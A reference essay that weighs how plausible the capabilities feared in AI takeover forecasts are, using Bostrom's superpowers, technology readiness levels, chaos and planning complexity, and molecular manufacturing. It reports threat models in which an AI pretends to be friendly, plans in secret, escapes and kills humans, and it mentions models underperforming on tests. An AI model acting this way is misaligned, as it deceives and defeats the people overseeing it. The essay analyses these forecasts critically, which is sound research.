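# How plausible the feared capabilities of advanced AI are, and how to judge forecasts of them

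## Which capabilities are feared and how technical maturity is graded

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system gains lasting control over humanity against human resistance. Forecasts of a takeover mostly concern superintelligence, a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. Some concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. In these forecasts, the systems can do things such as plan far ahead, persuade people, hack computers and invent weapons. Engineers can already test some of these abilities in existing models, but others do not exist in any system. Judging the forecasts requires a list of the abilities a takeover would need and a common measure of how far each has been demonstrated.

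### The claim and its six abilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A system able to take over the world would have what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas large enough "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book. The critique presents his argument as a chain of propositions. A capable machine starts improving its own intelligence. Further improvements are then easy to make, so its intelligence rises at an accelerating rate, in what Bostrom calls an intelligence explosion. The explosion probably gives the machine a decisive strategic advantage, and the machine then determines the fate of humanity. *Don't Fear the Reaper* objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that can be measured. This makes the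 chain hard to check, because no test can show when a machine has become intelligent enough.

Writers also set different thresholds for a strategic advantage. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* treats the threshold as relative to its time, since a technology that could have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) is stricter and requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. Sotala (2018) sets a lower threshold in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, where a "major strategic advantage" only has to be enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. For example, an AGI might act too early, and its plan might kill hundreds of millions of people but not everyone. Evidence that AI could help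 cause a catastrophe therefore doesn't establish that it could rule afterwards.

Bostrom breaks the ability to take over into six "superpowers", which the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* lists with their uses. Intelligence amplification lets the system raise its own intelligence. Strategizing helps it reach distant goals and overcome opposition. Social manipulation lets it escape human control, win support and steer what people do. Hacking lets it steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and is another way to escape human control. Technology research produces military force, surveillance or space transport, and economic productivity earns the money to pay for the rest. These six abilities are easier to examine than "intelligence" as a whole.

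Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that breaks into computers better than any human hacker would still lack the hacking superpower if the world's defenders, with their own AI systems, could together match it. But an AI need not gain all six superpowers at once, since a system strong in AI research might build the social skills it lacks.

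*Superintelligence 8* summarises a scenario in which researchers first make a "seed" AI that grows increasingly helpful at improving itself. The AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement and perhaps acquires any superpowers it lacks. It then secretly forms a robust long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes if necessary. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition. The secret stage depends on strategizing, the superpower closest to world-dominating planning, which is forming and carrying out a plan that gives an AI lasting control over humanity despite human resistance. The other superpowers provide the means to carry out the plan.

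Bostrom also thinks that quite modest abilities, even humanity's own, would be enough for an agent to take over much of the reachable universe, provided it is patient, is careful about existential risks and has no opponents. Without opponents, much of strategy is just patience. The feared ability is hard because others resist, so a planning test in which nobody fights back is only weak evidence about it.

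Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, restated the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that by default people lose control of a superhuman AI, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* says that the chapter, titled "We'd Lose", covers questions including how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer, and whether it would take a long time to gain a decisive technological lead. MIRI's research leadership puts the likelihood of human extinction at upward of 90% if governments don't respond aggressively in the near term. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves three questions unsettled,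 including whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of people, would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

AI might not need to plan better than humans to take over. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that "merely human-level" AI could win by quickly coming to rival human civilisation in total population and resources. This scenario depends less on strategic skill and more on economic productivity and on having enough computers to run so many copies.

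### The nine readiness levels

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a standard nine-step scale that engineers use to report how far a technology has progressed from idea to use. NASA introduced them to plan its space projects, and the European Commission adapted them slightly for its research funding. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Commission, describes the levels and applies them to AI.

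At TRL 1, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles, and the evidence may consist of paper studies. At TRL 2, they have formulated an application, but it is still speculative and may have no detailed analysis to support it. TRL 3 requires an experimental proof of concept, in which laboratory work confirms the predictions for separate elements that have not yet been integrated. At TRL 4, the basic components work together in the laboratory, but the assembly only roughly resembles the eventual system.

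At TRL 5, developers test the components in a "relevant environment", meaning conditions close to the real ones or a good simulation of them. At TRL 6, a representative prototype works in such an environment. TRL 7 is a large step because the prototype must work in the real setting, such as a clinic or a vehicle. At TRL 8, the finished system works in its final form under the expected conditions, and at TRL 9 it has worked successfully in actual use. Even then, general use sometimes reveals flaws, and the developers have to withdraw the system and reconsider its level, which may drop.

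A technology readiness level (TRL) applies to a technology in a particular setting. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of driverless trains, which may be ready for a subway but not for the general railway network.

### Readiness against generality

An AI technology's readiness score can change completely with the choice of setting, so the Commission's researchers plot readiness against generality. They order the versions of each technology so that each version covers all the tasks and conditions of the one before it, plus some more. For each version, they use the highest TRL that any research team or company has reached, rather than the average, because others quickly copy digital technology. Panels of specialists checked the scores, and error bars mark the cases where the level remained unclear. Both axes show only order, so the distance between two points has no meaning.

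The resulting curves mostly fall from left to right, because narrow systems reach high levels and general ones do not. A robotic vacuum cleaner, for example, is at TRL 9 because its makers restricted it to floors and simple paths. The level would be lower for a robot that also picks objects up, puts them back, and wipes vertical and horizontal surfaces while people and pets move about. The researchers read a steep drop as a sign that the general version needs new fundamental research, and a flat curve at middling levels as a sign that the obstacles lie more in safety, usability or public expectations.

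Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020) introduced the charts in the first edition of *AI Watch*. The scores are now out of date, since even the second edition appeared in 2022, before general-purpose chatbots came into wide use. The method remains more useful than the scores because it guards against a common mistake in arguments about takeover, which is to cite the high readiness of a narrow system as evidence about a general one. For example, the planning technologies in the Commission's sample include transport scheduling, where the vehicles and routes are known and there is no adversary. Planning against all of organised humanity would be about as far to the right on such a chart as a task can be.

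### Performance and breadth

A different scale, the Levels of AGI, grades systems by performance and breadth (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023, *Position*). Narrow systems handle a clearly scoped set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Level 0 means no AI. An "Emerging" system (Level 1) equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" (Level 2) means at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" (Level 3) the 90th, and "Exceptional" (Level 4) the 99th. A "Superhuman" system (Level 5) outperforms everyone. A general system must reach the stated performance on most tasks, and may do better on some. As of September 2023, the paper rated ChatGPT at Level 1 for general systems, although it already wrote short essays and simple code at Level 2. The chess program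 Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold were rated at Level 5 for narrow systems.

The same system can be graded differently on the two scales. Morris and colleagues hold that demonstrating an ability should be enough, even without deployment, since law, ethics and social custom may keep a capable system out of use. But TRL 9 requires actual use, so a laboratory model could rank as Expert on their scale and still be at TRL 4.

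The percentiles can't be applied directly to takeover, because they compare a machine with people who practise a skill, and there is no such population for taking over the world. A "Superhuman" rating also doesn't amount to a superpower in Bostrom's sense. AlphaFold outperforms the world's top scientists at its one task, but this doesn't bring its makers closer to world domination. Outperforming every individual, large groups of experts, and the rest of civilisation combined are separate achievements, but forecasts often conflate them by calling each "superhuman". Morris and colleagues expect worries about existential risk to arise mainly at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels of general systems.

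### Five maturity grades

The TRL scale's nine levels are too fine for abilities that researchers have tested in such different ways, so this reference condenses them into the five maturity grades in the table. No space agency, laboratory or government uses these five grades. The last column illustrates each grade with the same imagined vacuuming robot.

| Maturity grade | TRLs | What someone has shown | A floor-vacuuming robot |
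|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible in principle | 1–2 | Basic principles, or a concept for applying them | An article works out how a machine could steer by sensors and clean a floor |
| 2. Shown in a component test | 3–4 | Parts that work in the laboratory, singly or together | Steering and suction work on a bench |
| 3. Shown in a realistic simulation | 5–6 | Components or a prototype working in conditions like the real ones | A prototype cleans a mock living room |
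| 4. Shown in the world | 7 | A prototype working in the real setting | The prototype cleans several real homes |
| 5. Dependable in the world | 8–9 | A finished system that works as expected in regular use | Households run it every day |

Robotic vacuum cleaners have long been at grade 5. The general household cleaner in the Commission's example would need a separate entry, and so would every broader version of a feared ability. "Hacking", for instance, covers both breaking into a poorly secured server and keeping control of a hostile state's networks over the long term, so a single grade would mislead.

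The step from grade 3 to grade 4 is also larger for some capabilities than for others. A simulated company network can run the same software as a real one, so success there carries over fairly well, except for how defenders react. A simulated war or election leaves out most of what decides real ones.

### Speed and single successes

A grade describes a technology's maturity at one date, not how fast it is improving. Of two abilities at grade 2, one may reach grade 4 in a year and the other in a century. Past experience with hardware is a poor guide to this pace because AI moves from scientific papers to products faster than non-digital technologies do, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues observe. Morris and colleagues add that progress between their levels may be uneven, and that a system which learns new skills could speed up the rest of that progress. A low grade therefore cannot by itself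 refute a forecast that an ability will arrive soon. Anyone who accepts or rejects such a forecast needs a further argument about how fast the ability will improve.

Grade 5 is also partly a measure of dependability, which matters to a customer but may matter little to an attacker who can retry without limit or penalty. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 1% success rate would make a product worthless, but it gives an attacker a 63% chance of getting in at least once in a hundred attempts.

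The arithmetic depends on attempts that take few resources, are independent and go unnoticed. A hundred tries against a well-defended target may all fail for the same reason. Small failure rates also add up when every step of a plan must succeed, so a plan with twenty steps, each 95% likely to succeed, has only a 36% chance of success. A failed step in a takeover may also alert the people the plan is meant to defeat. Low reliability is therefore little reassurance about break-ins but considerably more about a long campaign of conquest, at least while the system cannot notice and repair its own failures.

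### Reading a demonstration or a failure

A capability counts as demonstrated here when an existing system has shown it under reported conditions that others can examine. A claim is an extrapolation when it concerns times, task lengths, settings or kinds of ability outside the range that anyone has measured. Every forecast extrapolates somewhere, so the term is not a criticism, but how far a forecast extrapolates matters. Expecting a model that completes one-hour tasks to complete two-hour tasks soon is a small extrapolation. Inferring from the same results that it could outwit every government is a much larger one, because the task length, the setting and the kind of ability all change.

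Bostrom's argument starts with a long extrapolation of this sort. He attributes humanity's dominant position to a slightly larger set of cognitive functions than other animals have, and infers that a machine with a further gain in intelligence would gain power in a similar way. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, replies that the much larger growth of brains before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asks why it should not be like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. A participant in the discussion below the summary suggested that people may have grown powerful mainly because they became better at storing and passing on knowledge, rather than because of general intelligence. The human case shows that a large jump in power can follow a modest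 biological change, but it is a single case with several possible causes, so it cannot establish how much power the next gain in intelligence would bring.

Capability, what a system can do, also differs from propensity, what it tends to do when free to choose. A locksmith, for example, can burgle houses but mostly does not. Bostrom treats the two separately. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* lists the power to bring all of Earth's resources under control as one premise and the independence of goals from ability as another. MIRI links capability and propensity more closely, arguing that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. If that is right, a good long-range planner already pursues some goal, but showing that the goal leads to a takeover would still require a further argument.

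Tests often mix up capability and propensity. When an evaluator instructs a model to break into a network and it succeeds, that is evidence of capability but hardly any evidence that the model would do so unasked. A model that does nothing harmful when left to itself may still be capable of harm, because the test only measured its propensity under those conditions.

A failed test is even weaker evidence, because performance depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best results. In a mild example, Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought that most users might get only Competent results, because few people knew how to write good prompts. A test that finds no ability covers only the prompts, tools and budget its testers tried, and another team may find a combination that works better. A model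 disposed to underperform on tests would also fail, even if it had the ability.

Some failures must count against an ability, or the claim that a system has it could never be refuted. Failures are stronger evidence when several independent teams try hard, give the model the tools and money that a real attacker would have, and report what they attempted. A failure after ten minutes in a plain chat window is weaker evidence. But one well-documented success is enough to show that the ability exists, though not how often the system would succeed again or whether it could do so outside the laboratory.

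## What theory says about the limits of prediction and planning

If physics or mathematics rules out an ability, nobody needs to test an AI for it. Planning well enough to dominate the world would be ruled out if no mind could predict enough of what the world will do or search through enough possible plans. Physicists and computer scientists have proved limits on both prediction and search, and sceptics cite them against takeover forecasts. How much these limits would constrain an AI depends on what a takeover plan would require.

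### The standard a superintelligence would have to meet

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes superintelligence concretely enough to discuss its limits. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly an entire research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem. It should also finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because with later tools they might first build a superintelligence and hand it the problem.

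This is a high bar, but lower than Bostrom's bar for a superpower. A system that barely cleared it could outthink a very large company from 2010, but would face governments, armies and firms with far more people, current technology and their own AI systems.

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind think AI is unlikely to stop improving at about the human level, at least if groups of AI systems count as well as single ones. People can copy a program exactly, including everything it has learned, and run it faster on better hardware. The copies can also share their experience in far more detail than people can. Even if no single model ever became cleverer than a typical person, more computing power would allow millions of them to work together. The main question is whether such a group would be much more capable than its members, and for which tasks, and the team treats it as open. Copies can easily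 divide up a search of a million documents, but they may not be able to divide up a single strategic judgement. The team's argument also doesn't establish where above the human level improvement would stop.

Mathematicians have defined an ideal agent, called AIXI, that represents an upper limit on prediction and planning. AIXI treats every world a computer could simulate as a hypothesis and initially gives more weight to the simpler ones. It revises the weights as it makes observations, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all the hypotheses. No other agent does better on average under this weighting, though an agent designed for a particular world may do better there. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approximate it. Even AIXI starts out not knowing which world it is in and has to learn from observation, so there is a limit to how much any mind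 can learn from a given amount of data.

The DeepMind report also has a table of more familiar limits. Physics limits how fast signals travel, how fast a computer of a given size can run and how much information fits into a given space. Construction takes time and energy. Measurements have finite precision, some calculations take impractically long, and some questions in logic have no computable answer. If nobody can simulate an organism, economy or society well enough, experiments on it have to run in real time. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

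Some of these limits, such as the speed of light, would hardly affect a planner on Earth, since a radio signal could circle the planet about seven times a second. The need for real-time experiments matters more, because an AI cannot observe how a population responds to a shock until it responds. The theory is most developed for the limits on prediction and computation, which both directly affect planning.

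### How errors grow in a game of pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how quickly a tiny error spoils a prediction. He simplifies the game to a ball that rolls without friction on a flat board and bounces between three round disks. Each disk has radius *R* = 2 cm, and the gap between any two disks is *L* = 5 cm.

Suppose two balls head for the same disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points where its surface faces slightly different directions, at least *d*/*R* apart in angle. Bouncing doubles this difference, just as tilting a mirror by one degree turns the reflected light by two, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. When they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least (2*L*/*R*) × *d* apart. With Heninger's numbers, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so every bounce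 multiplies the error by at least five.

After *N* bounces, the error has grown by a factor of at least 5^*N*. If the initial error is the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, twelve bounces multiply it by roughly 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of a disk might miss it. Finer instruments would not solve this, because at the atomic scale, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that measuring the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain, and the velocity error then grows in the same way.

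Physicists call a system chaotic when small errors in it grow exponentially. If the error grows at a rate *λ*, a forecast stays useful for a time of about

*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error).

Better measurement reduces only the initial error, which is inside the logarithm. For pinball, the corresponding formula is *N* = log(tolerable error ÷ initial error) ÷ log 5, and the table uses it with a tolerable error of 2 cm.

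| Error in the ball's initial position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometre (about the width of an atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring ten million times more precisely, to the width of an atom instead of a millimetre, extends the forecast by only ten bounces. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds about 1.4 bounces, however good the instruments already are.

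Weather forecasters face a similar barrier. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) says that detailed simulations of the atmosphere are useful for only about ten days ahead, after which historical averages for the place give better predictions. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next April, but can say how often it usually rains in April. Some chaotic systems don't allow even this, because their statistics also change unpredictably.

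Chaos rules out one kind of takeover plan. In this plan, an AI confined to a computer makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories building lethal machines. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from AI Impacts, the research group that published both analyses of chaos, calls such plans ridiculous because somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on a chaotic system that nobody can predict. The page also acknowledges that few people's concern about AI depends on plans like this.

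Chaos may also make individual people harder to manipulate. An AI with a perfect simulation of someone's brain could test thousands of remarks on the copy and use the most effective one. But neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and errors in simulating them typically grow substantially in less than a second. Where the brain is chaotic, a copy would soon stop behaving like the original. Researchers don't know how far this applies to the brain as a whole. Much of human behaviour is also predictable without simulating neurons, and advertisers and fraudsters already influence people by relying on common reactions. The argument therefore counts more against exact control of a particular person than against persuasion in general.

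### How hard it is to find a plan

A planner that could predict the result of every action would still have to find a sequence of actions that reaches its goal. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied a very simple form of this problem. STRIPS, an early planning system, describes the world as a list of statements that are each true or false. An action requires certain statements to hold beforehand and changes whether some statements are true. The goal is a set of statements that should hold at the end. A world with only 300 statements has 2^300 possible states, or about 10^90.

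Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A problem is in the class PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in that class. Planning needs little memory because a program can pick a possible state for the middle of the plan, check each half separately, and keep halving. It only has to store a few states at a time, but it may have to try an enormous number of midpoints. To show that planning is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, Bylander translated the steps of any computation with limited memory into STRIPS actions. A fast method for every planning problem would therefore also solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved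 that it doesn't.

This result holds even if the planner knows the initial state completely and every action works as expected. Planning is harder still when several agents must act together and each sees only part of the situation. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in the early 2000s) compares three cases in which actions have uncertain results. A computer can find the best policy in a reasonable time for a single agent that sees everything. The problem is PSPACE-complete for a single agent with partial information, and NEXP-complete for two or more agents with separate partial information. No method can solve every case of the multi-agent problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. In the worst case, the time probably grows doubly exponentially, like 2 raised to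 the power 2^*n*.

The difficulty comes from having to decide in advance what each agent will do after everything it might observe. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of ten steps and makes one of two possible observations between steps. It can face 1,023 situations, so it has 2^1023 possible policies, or about 10^308. An agent working alone can condense what it has seen into a single estimate of the state of the world. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that a team generally cannot do this, because each member must also allow for what the others may have seen.

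The theorem is relevant to a takeover by many copies of an AI if the copies must hide from people and can't communicate freely. If they could share all their observations instantly, they could act as a single agent, and the extra difficulty would disappear. Human defenders have the same problem when their agencies can't or won't share information. Neither theorem includes an opponent trying to defeat the plan. Adding one can't make the worst case easier, but the theorems don't measure how much harder it becomes.

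### Why the worst case may not matter

A complexity theorem describes how hard the hardest cases become as problems grow, and usually concerns exact solutions. The cases planners meet in practice may be much easier. Bylander gives the example of rearranging stacks of blocks on a table. A slightly modified version is easy, because the planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Other researchers had shown that finding the shortest plan is hard, but a planner that accepts some wasted moves can avoid that difficulty.

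*Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that working planners often succeed despite Bylander's theorem. Bylander attributed such success to methods that exploit the structure of a particular domain. *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (2012) describes another widely used method, which is to solve a simplified version of the problem and use the answer to guide the search for a plan that solves the original.

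A worst-case limit may be little help in predicting who wins a contest. Provably perfect chess would require a search through more possible games than any computer could examine, so even a superintelligence couldn't play it. But chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s by using good approximations and a limited search. The same theorems apply to people, who still manage to plan wars and vaccination campaigns. Anyone who argues from complexity that an AI couldn't take over would have to show that the problem is hard for the AI in a way that affects the outcome.

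### Diminishing returns to reasoning

Extra intelligence may be of little use in the domains that would decide a takeover, even if it wins at chess. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proving theorems and writing code. But most important decisions concern societies, markets and other open-ended systems, where reliable information is scarce. Once a reasoner has drawn the available conclusions from the available facts, further reasoning adds little. Crime statistics may show where burglaries are likely, for example, but no intelligence could work out from them who will commit which burglary and when.

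Heylighen applies the same point to an AI that improves its own program. The AI might become faster and make fewer mistakes, but it would learn nothing new about the outside world without interacting with it. This is a sound objection to the idea that an AI could become nearly omniscient by reasoning in isolation. It is weaker against an AI with access to sensors, laboratories, company records and millions of conversations, which could keep gathering facts. Heylighen also cites early evidence that AI agents do worse than people on open-ended research questions, but this evidence describes the agents of 2026 and does not show that later agents will have the same limit.

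AI Impacts summarises a related argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters most for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less for long-term goals, where even the best planners rely on rules of thumb. In Swedish data, doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman infer that leading an organisation over many years depends less on intelligence, and that people with narrow AI tools could therefore compete with a superintelligence.

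AI Impacts accepts that the advantage may be smaller than expected but doubts that it is close to zero. Good rules of thumb are hard to find, and chief executives may need other qualities, such as charisma, that trade off against test scores. The data also cover only the human range of ability, so applying them to superintelligence is a long extrapolation.

Heylighen also argues that too many things could go wrong for an AI to plan for them all. An AI that tried to eliminate every possible obstacle would have to consider storms, rust, rodents, software faults and every human being, along with all the interactions between its countermeasures. No computer could complete that list, but human planners succeed without completing one. Heylighen explains that language models avoid searching through all the possibilities by going straight to plausible next steps, which they learned from human writing.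 A model could use the same shortcut to plan a takeover. He replies that it wouldn't, because it learned human values along with human knowledge, but that reply concerns what the model would be inclined to do rather than what it could do.

### Planning without long-range prediction

All of these arguments are weaker if a planner doesn't need to predict the unpredictable parts of the world. Professional pinball players rarely let the ball bounce among the disks. As Heninger describes, they catch it on a flipper, aim at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers, and repeat. Their plan is robust, meaning it works across the range of things that might happen. Similarly, an AI seeking political influence would not have to predict an election if it could make itself useful to both parties. Money and computing power would also be useful in many futures.

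Feedback is a second way to deal with chaos. The pinball calculation assumes that nobody touches the ball after launch. If a player could measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after each bounce and nudge it back on course, the error would grow to only about half a millimetre before the next correction, and the game could continue indefinitely. Engineers also use rapid vibration to hold some unstable pendulums upright. People can even partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, though AI Impacts notes that they would have to adjust the inputs every day.

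A planner also needs only to do better than its opponents, who can't predict chaotic systems either. Human conquerors have succeeded without perfect foresight. But chaos does reduce the value of an advantage. In Heninger's game, a player whose instruments are a thousand times more precise can predict only about four bounces further ahead. Those four bounces might decide one contest and make no difference in another, and the formula doesn't show which kind a takeover would be.

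These replies show that unpredictability doesn't make a takeover impossible, but they don't show that one would be feasible. Feedback requires sensors, the means to act and enough time between corrections. An AI working in secret would have to limit its corrections, because each one might expose it. Some steps, such as an open attack, might allow no second attempt. Human opponents, unlike a pinball, can also try to escape control by hiding information, changing their routines and deliberately acting at random. Robust plans need spare resources, which an AI at an early stage may not have. How serious these difficulties are depends on the plan and the opponents.

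### What the proofs establish

Theory rules out an omniscient planner and any plan that relies on a long chain of exactly predicted events, but not a planner good enough to defeat humanity. Theory alone can therefore place world-dominating planning at grade 1 (possible in principle) but no higher, because the higher grades require a working system. Even grade 1 rests on there being no known law against such a planner and on general arguments about copying, speed and search, from which nobody has derived a method that would work.

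Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind concede that negative results from complexity theory may be "quite vacuous" in practice, because approximate methods often perform very well with a small fraction of the computation. They add that it is hard to tell from the limits in their table whether a superintelligence could do specific things such as cure ageing. Proofs that a problem is hard even to solve approximately would be more useful, but theorists know much less about such problems. For many problems, researchers may only be able to learn how good an approximation can be by building and running it. The team therefore recommends studying capabilities mainly by experiment, with theory in support. A proof that a takeover is infeasible would first need a precise statement of the problem, including what the human opponents know, what they can do and how quickly they respond.

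## Engineering studies of the weapons and machines a takeover would need

A plan to take over the world needs weapons, machines or helpers, and in some takeover stories these depend on technology that nobody has built. In a well-known story by Yudkowsky, quoted in the essay *Set Sail For Fail?*, an AI gets an unwitting person to assemble a microscopic factory from molecules ordered online. The factory then builds tiny machines that kill everyone. Testing an AI model can't show whether such a factory is possible, but engineers can study a machine long before anyone can build it.

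### Judging a machine before anyone can build it

The American engineer Eric Drexler calls this kind of study exploratory engineering. The designer works out a machine in enough detail to check it against known physics, without considering whether it could be built today. LessWrong's *exploratory engineering* explains that the design leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering.

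Drexler's usual example is the rocket. In the passage that Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) reprints, he recalls that nobody in the early 20th century could build a large aerospace vehicle. But physicists understood rocket propulsion, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. The central calculation is short:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel).

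Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, the rocket must weigh 23 times as much with fuel as without it, which leaves only about 4% of the launch mass for tanks, engines and cargo. With two stages, each has to gain only 4.7 kilometres per second, and about 21% of the mass at the start of each burn can be something other than the fuel for that burn. With three stages, the share rises to 35%. A designer who had badly underestimated the weight of the tanks could therefore add a stage, and the conclusion that rockets can reach orbit would still be correct.

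A wide margin of this kind makes the method credible. Farnam Street lists the contrasts Drexler draws between science and engineering. Scientists look for precise predictions, and a single failure can disprove a theory. Engineers look for designs with a robust margin of safety and need only one that works, however many others failed.

The method gives a lower limit on what a mature technology could do, but no date for its arrival. When Senator Al Gore asked Drexler how far molecular machinery might get by 2010, Drexler said he could calculate how the machinery would behave but not how fast a research programme would progress.

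### From Szilard's idea to a weapon in twelve years

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a weapon that began as a theoretical idea. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a report of the speech and thought of a way atoms might produce power. If a neutron struck an atom and the atom released two neutrons, those two could strike two more atoms, and the number of reactions would double at every step.

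Szilard knew of no element that behaved like this. He patented the idea, tested several elements without success, and by late 1938 was ready to give up the patent. That December, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Within months, teams in New York and Paris found that a splitting nucleus releases more than one neutron on average. Enrico Fermi's group ran the first self-sustaining reaction in Chicago in December 1942, and the United States tested a weapon in July 1945.

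### Molecular manufacturing since 1992

Drexler applied his method to molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing. In the machines he analysed in his book *Nanosystems* (1992), arrays of devices much smaller than a cell carry reactive molecules to chosen places and press them together until they bond. He estimated the speed of such a factory in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015). A device that moves molecules spaced one nanometre apart at 10 centimetres per second could perform 100 million reactions a second. Drexler divided this figure by 100 to allow for the larger machinery that joins the pieces. Even at the lower rate, a metre-sized factory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling.

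If every new factory did the same, one would become more than a thousand in under three hours. Shortages of energy and material would eventually stop the doubling. Takeover stories use the idea because an AI with one such machine would hardly need anyone else's industry. Open Philanthropy adds that the technology would probably make new weapons quick and cheap to produce from an extremely small manufacturing base.

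Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued from 2001 that such machines could not work. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) summarises his two objections. The "fat fingers" objection is that controlling a reaction means controlling about ten atoms at once, and there would not be room for that many manipulators. The "sticky fingers" objection is that an atom would stick to the manipulator instead of coming off. Drexler replied that controlling about three atoms is enough, and that experimenters had already placed single atoms where they wanted them. He also complained that he had never proposed the machine Smalley was attacking, one that could build anything.

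The physicist Richard Jones raises objections that are harder to answer with a single experiment. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he argues that strong surface forces and Brownian motion, the constant jostling caused by heat, could disrupt machines that copy the gears and bearings of ordinary engineering, especially outside a very cold vacuum. He also sees a huge gap between present technology and the goal, and notes that even supporters disagree about how to close it.

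A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006 in *A Matter of Size*. It accepted that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform, but judged that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies they would eventually reach, or which line of research would lead to them. Drexler later counted this among the "favourable" preliminary assessments. That is a generous reading, because although the committee did not find the idea impossible, it lacked the confidence that wide margins are supposed to provide. The economist Robin Hanson trusts the calculations more, and writes in *My Critique Of Drexler* that little in the book is "likely to be very wrong".

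Experiments have progressed slowly. In 1990, before the book appeared, Don Eigler's group spelled out "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on nickel at 4 kelvin (−269°C). In 2003 a Japanese group used only mechanical force to pick single silicon atoms off a silicon surface and put them back. A 2008 theoretical study proposed a set of tools for building diamond atom by atom, but Rintamaki found no published experiment that had directly followed it up by 2024.

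The newest results come from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, which described its method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026). A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp probe over a surface, and the arrangement of the last few atoms on the probe is hard to control. In the company's method, tailored molecules fixed to the surface act as the tools instead, and the probe brings the workpiece to them.

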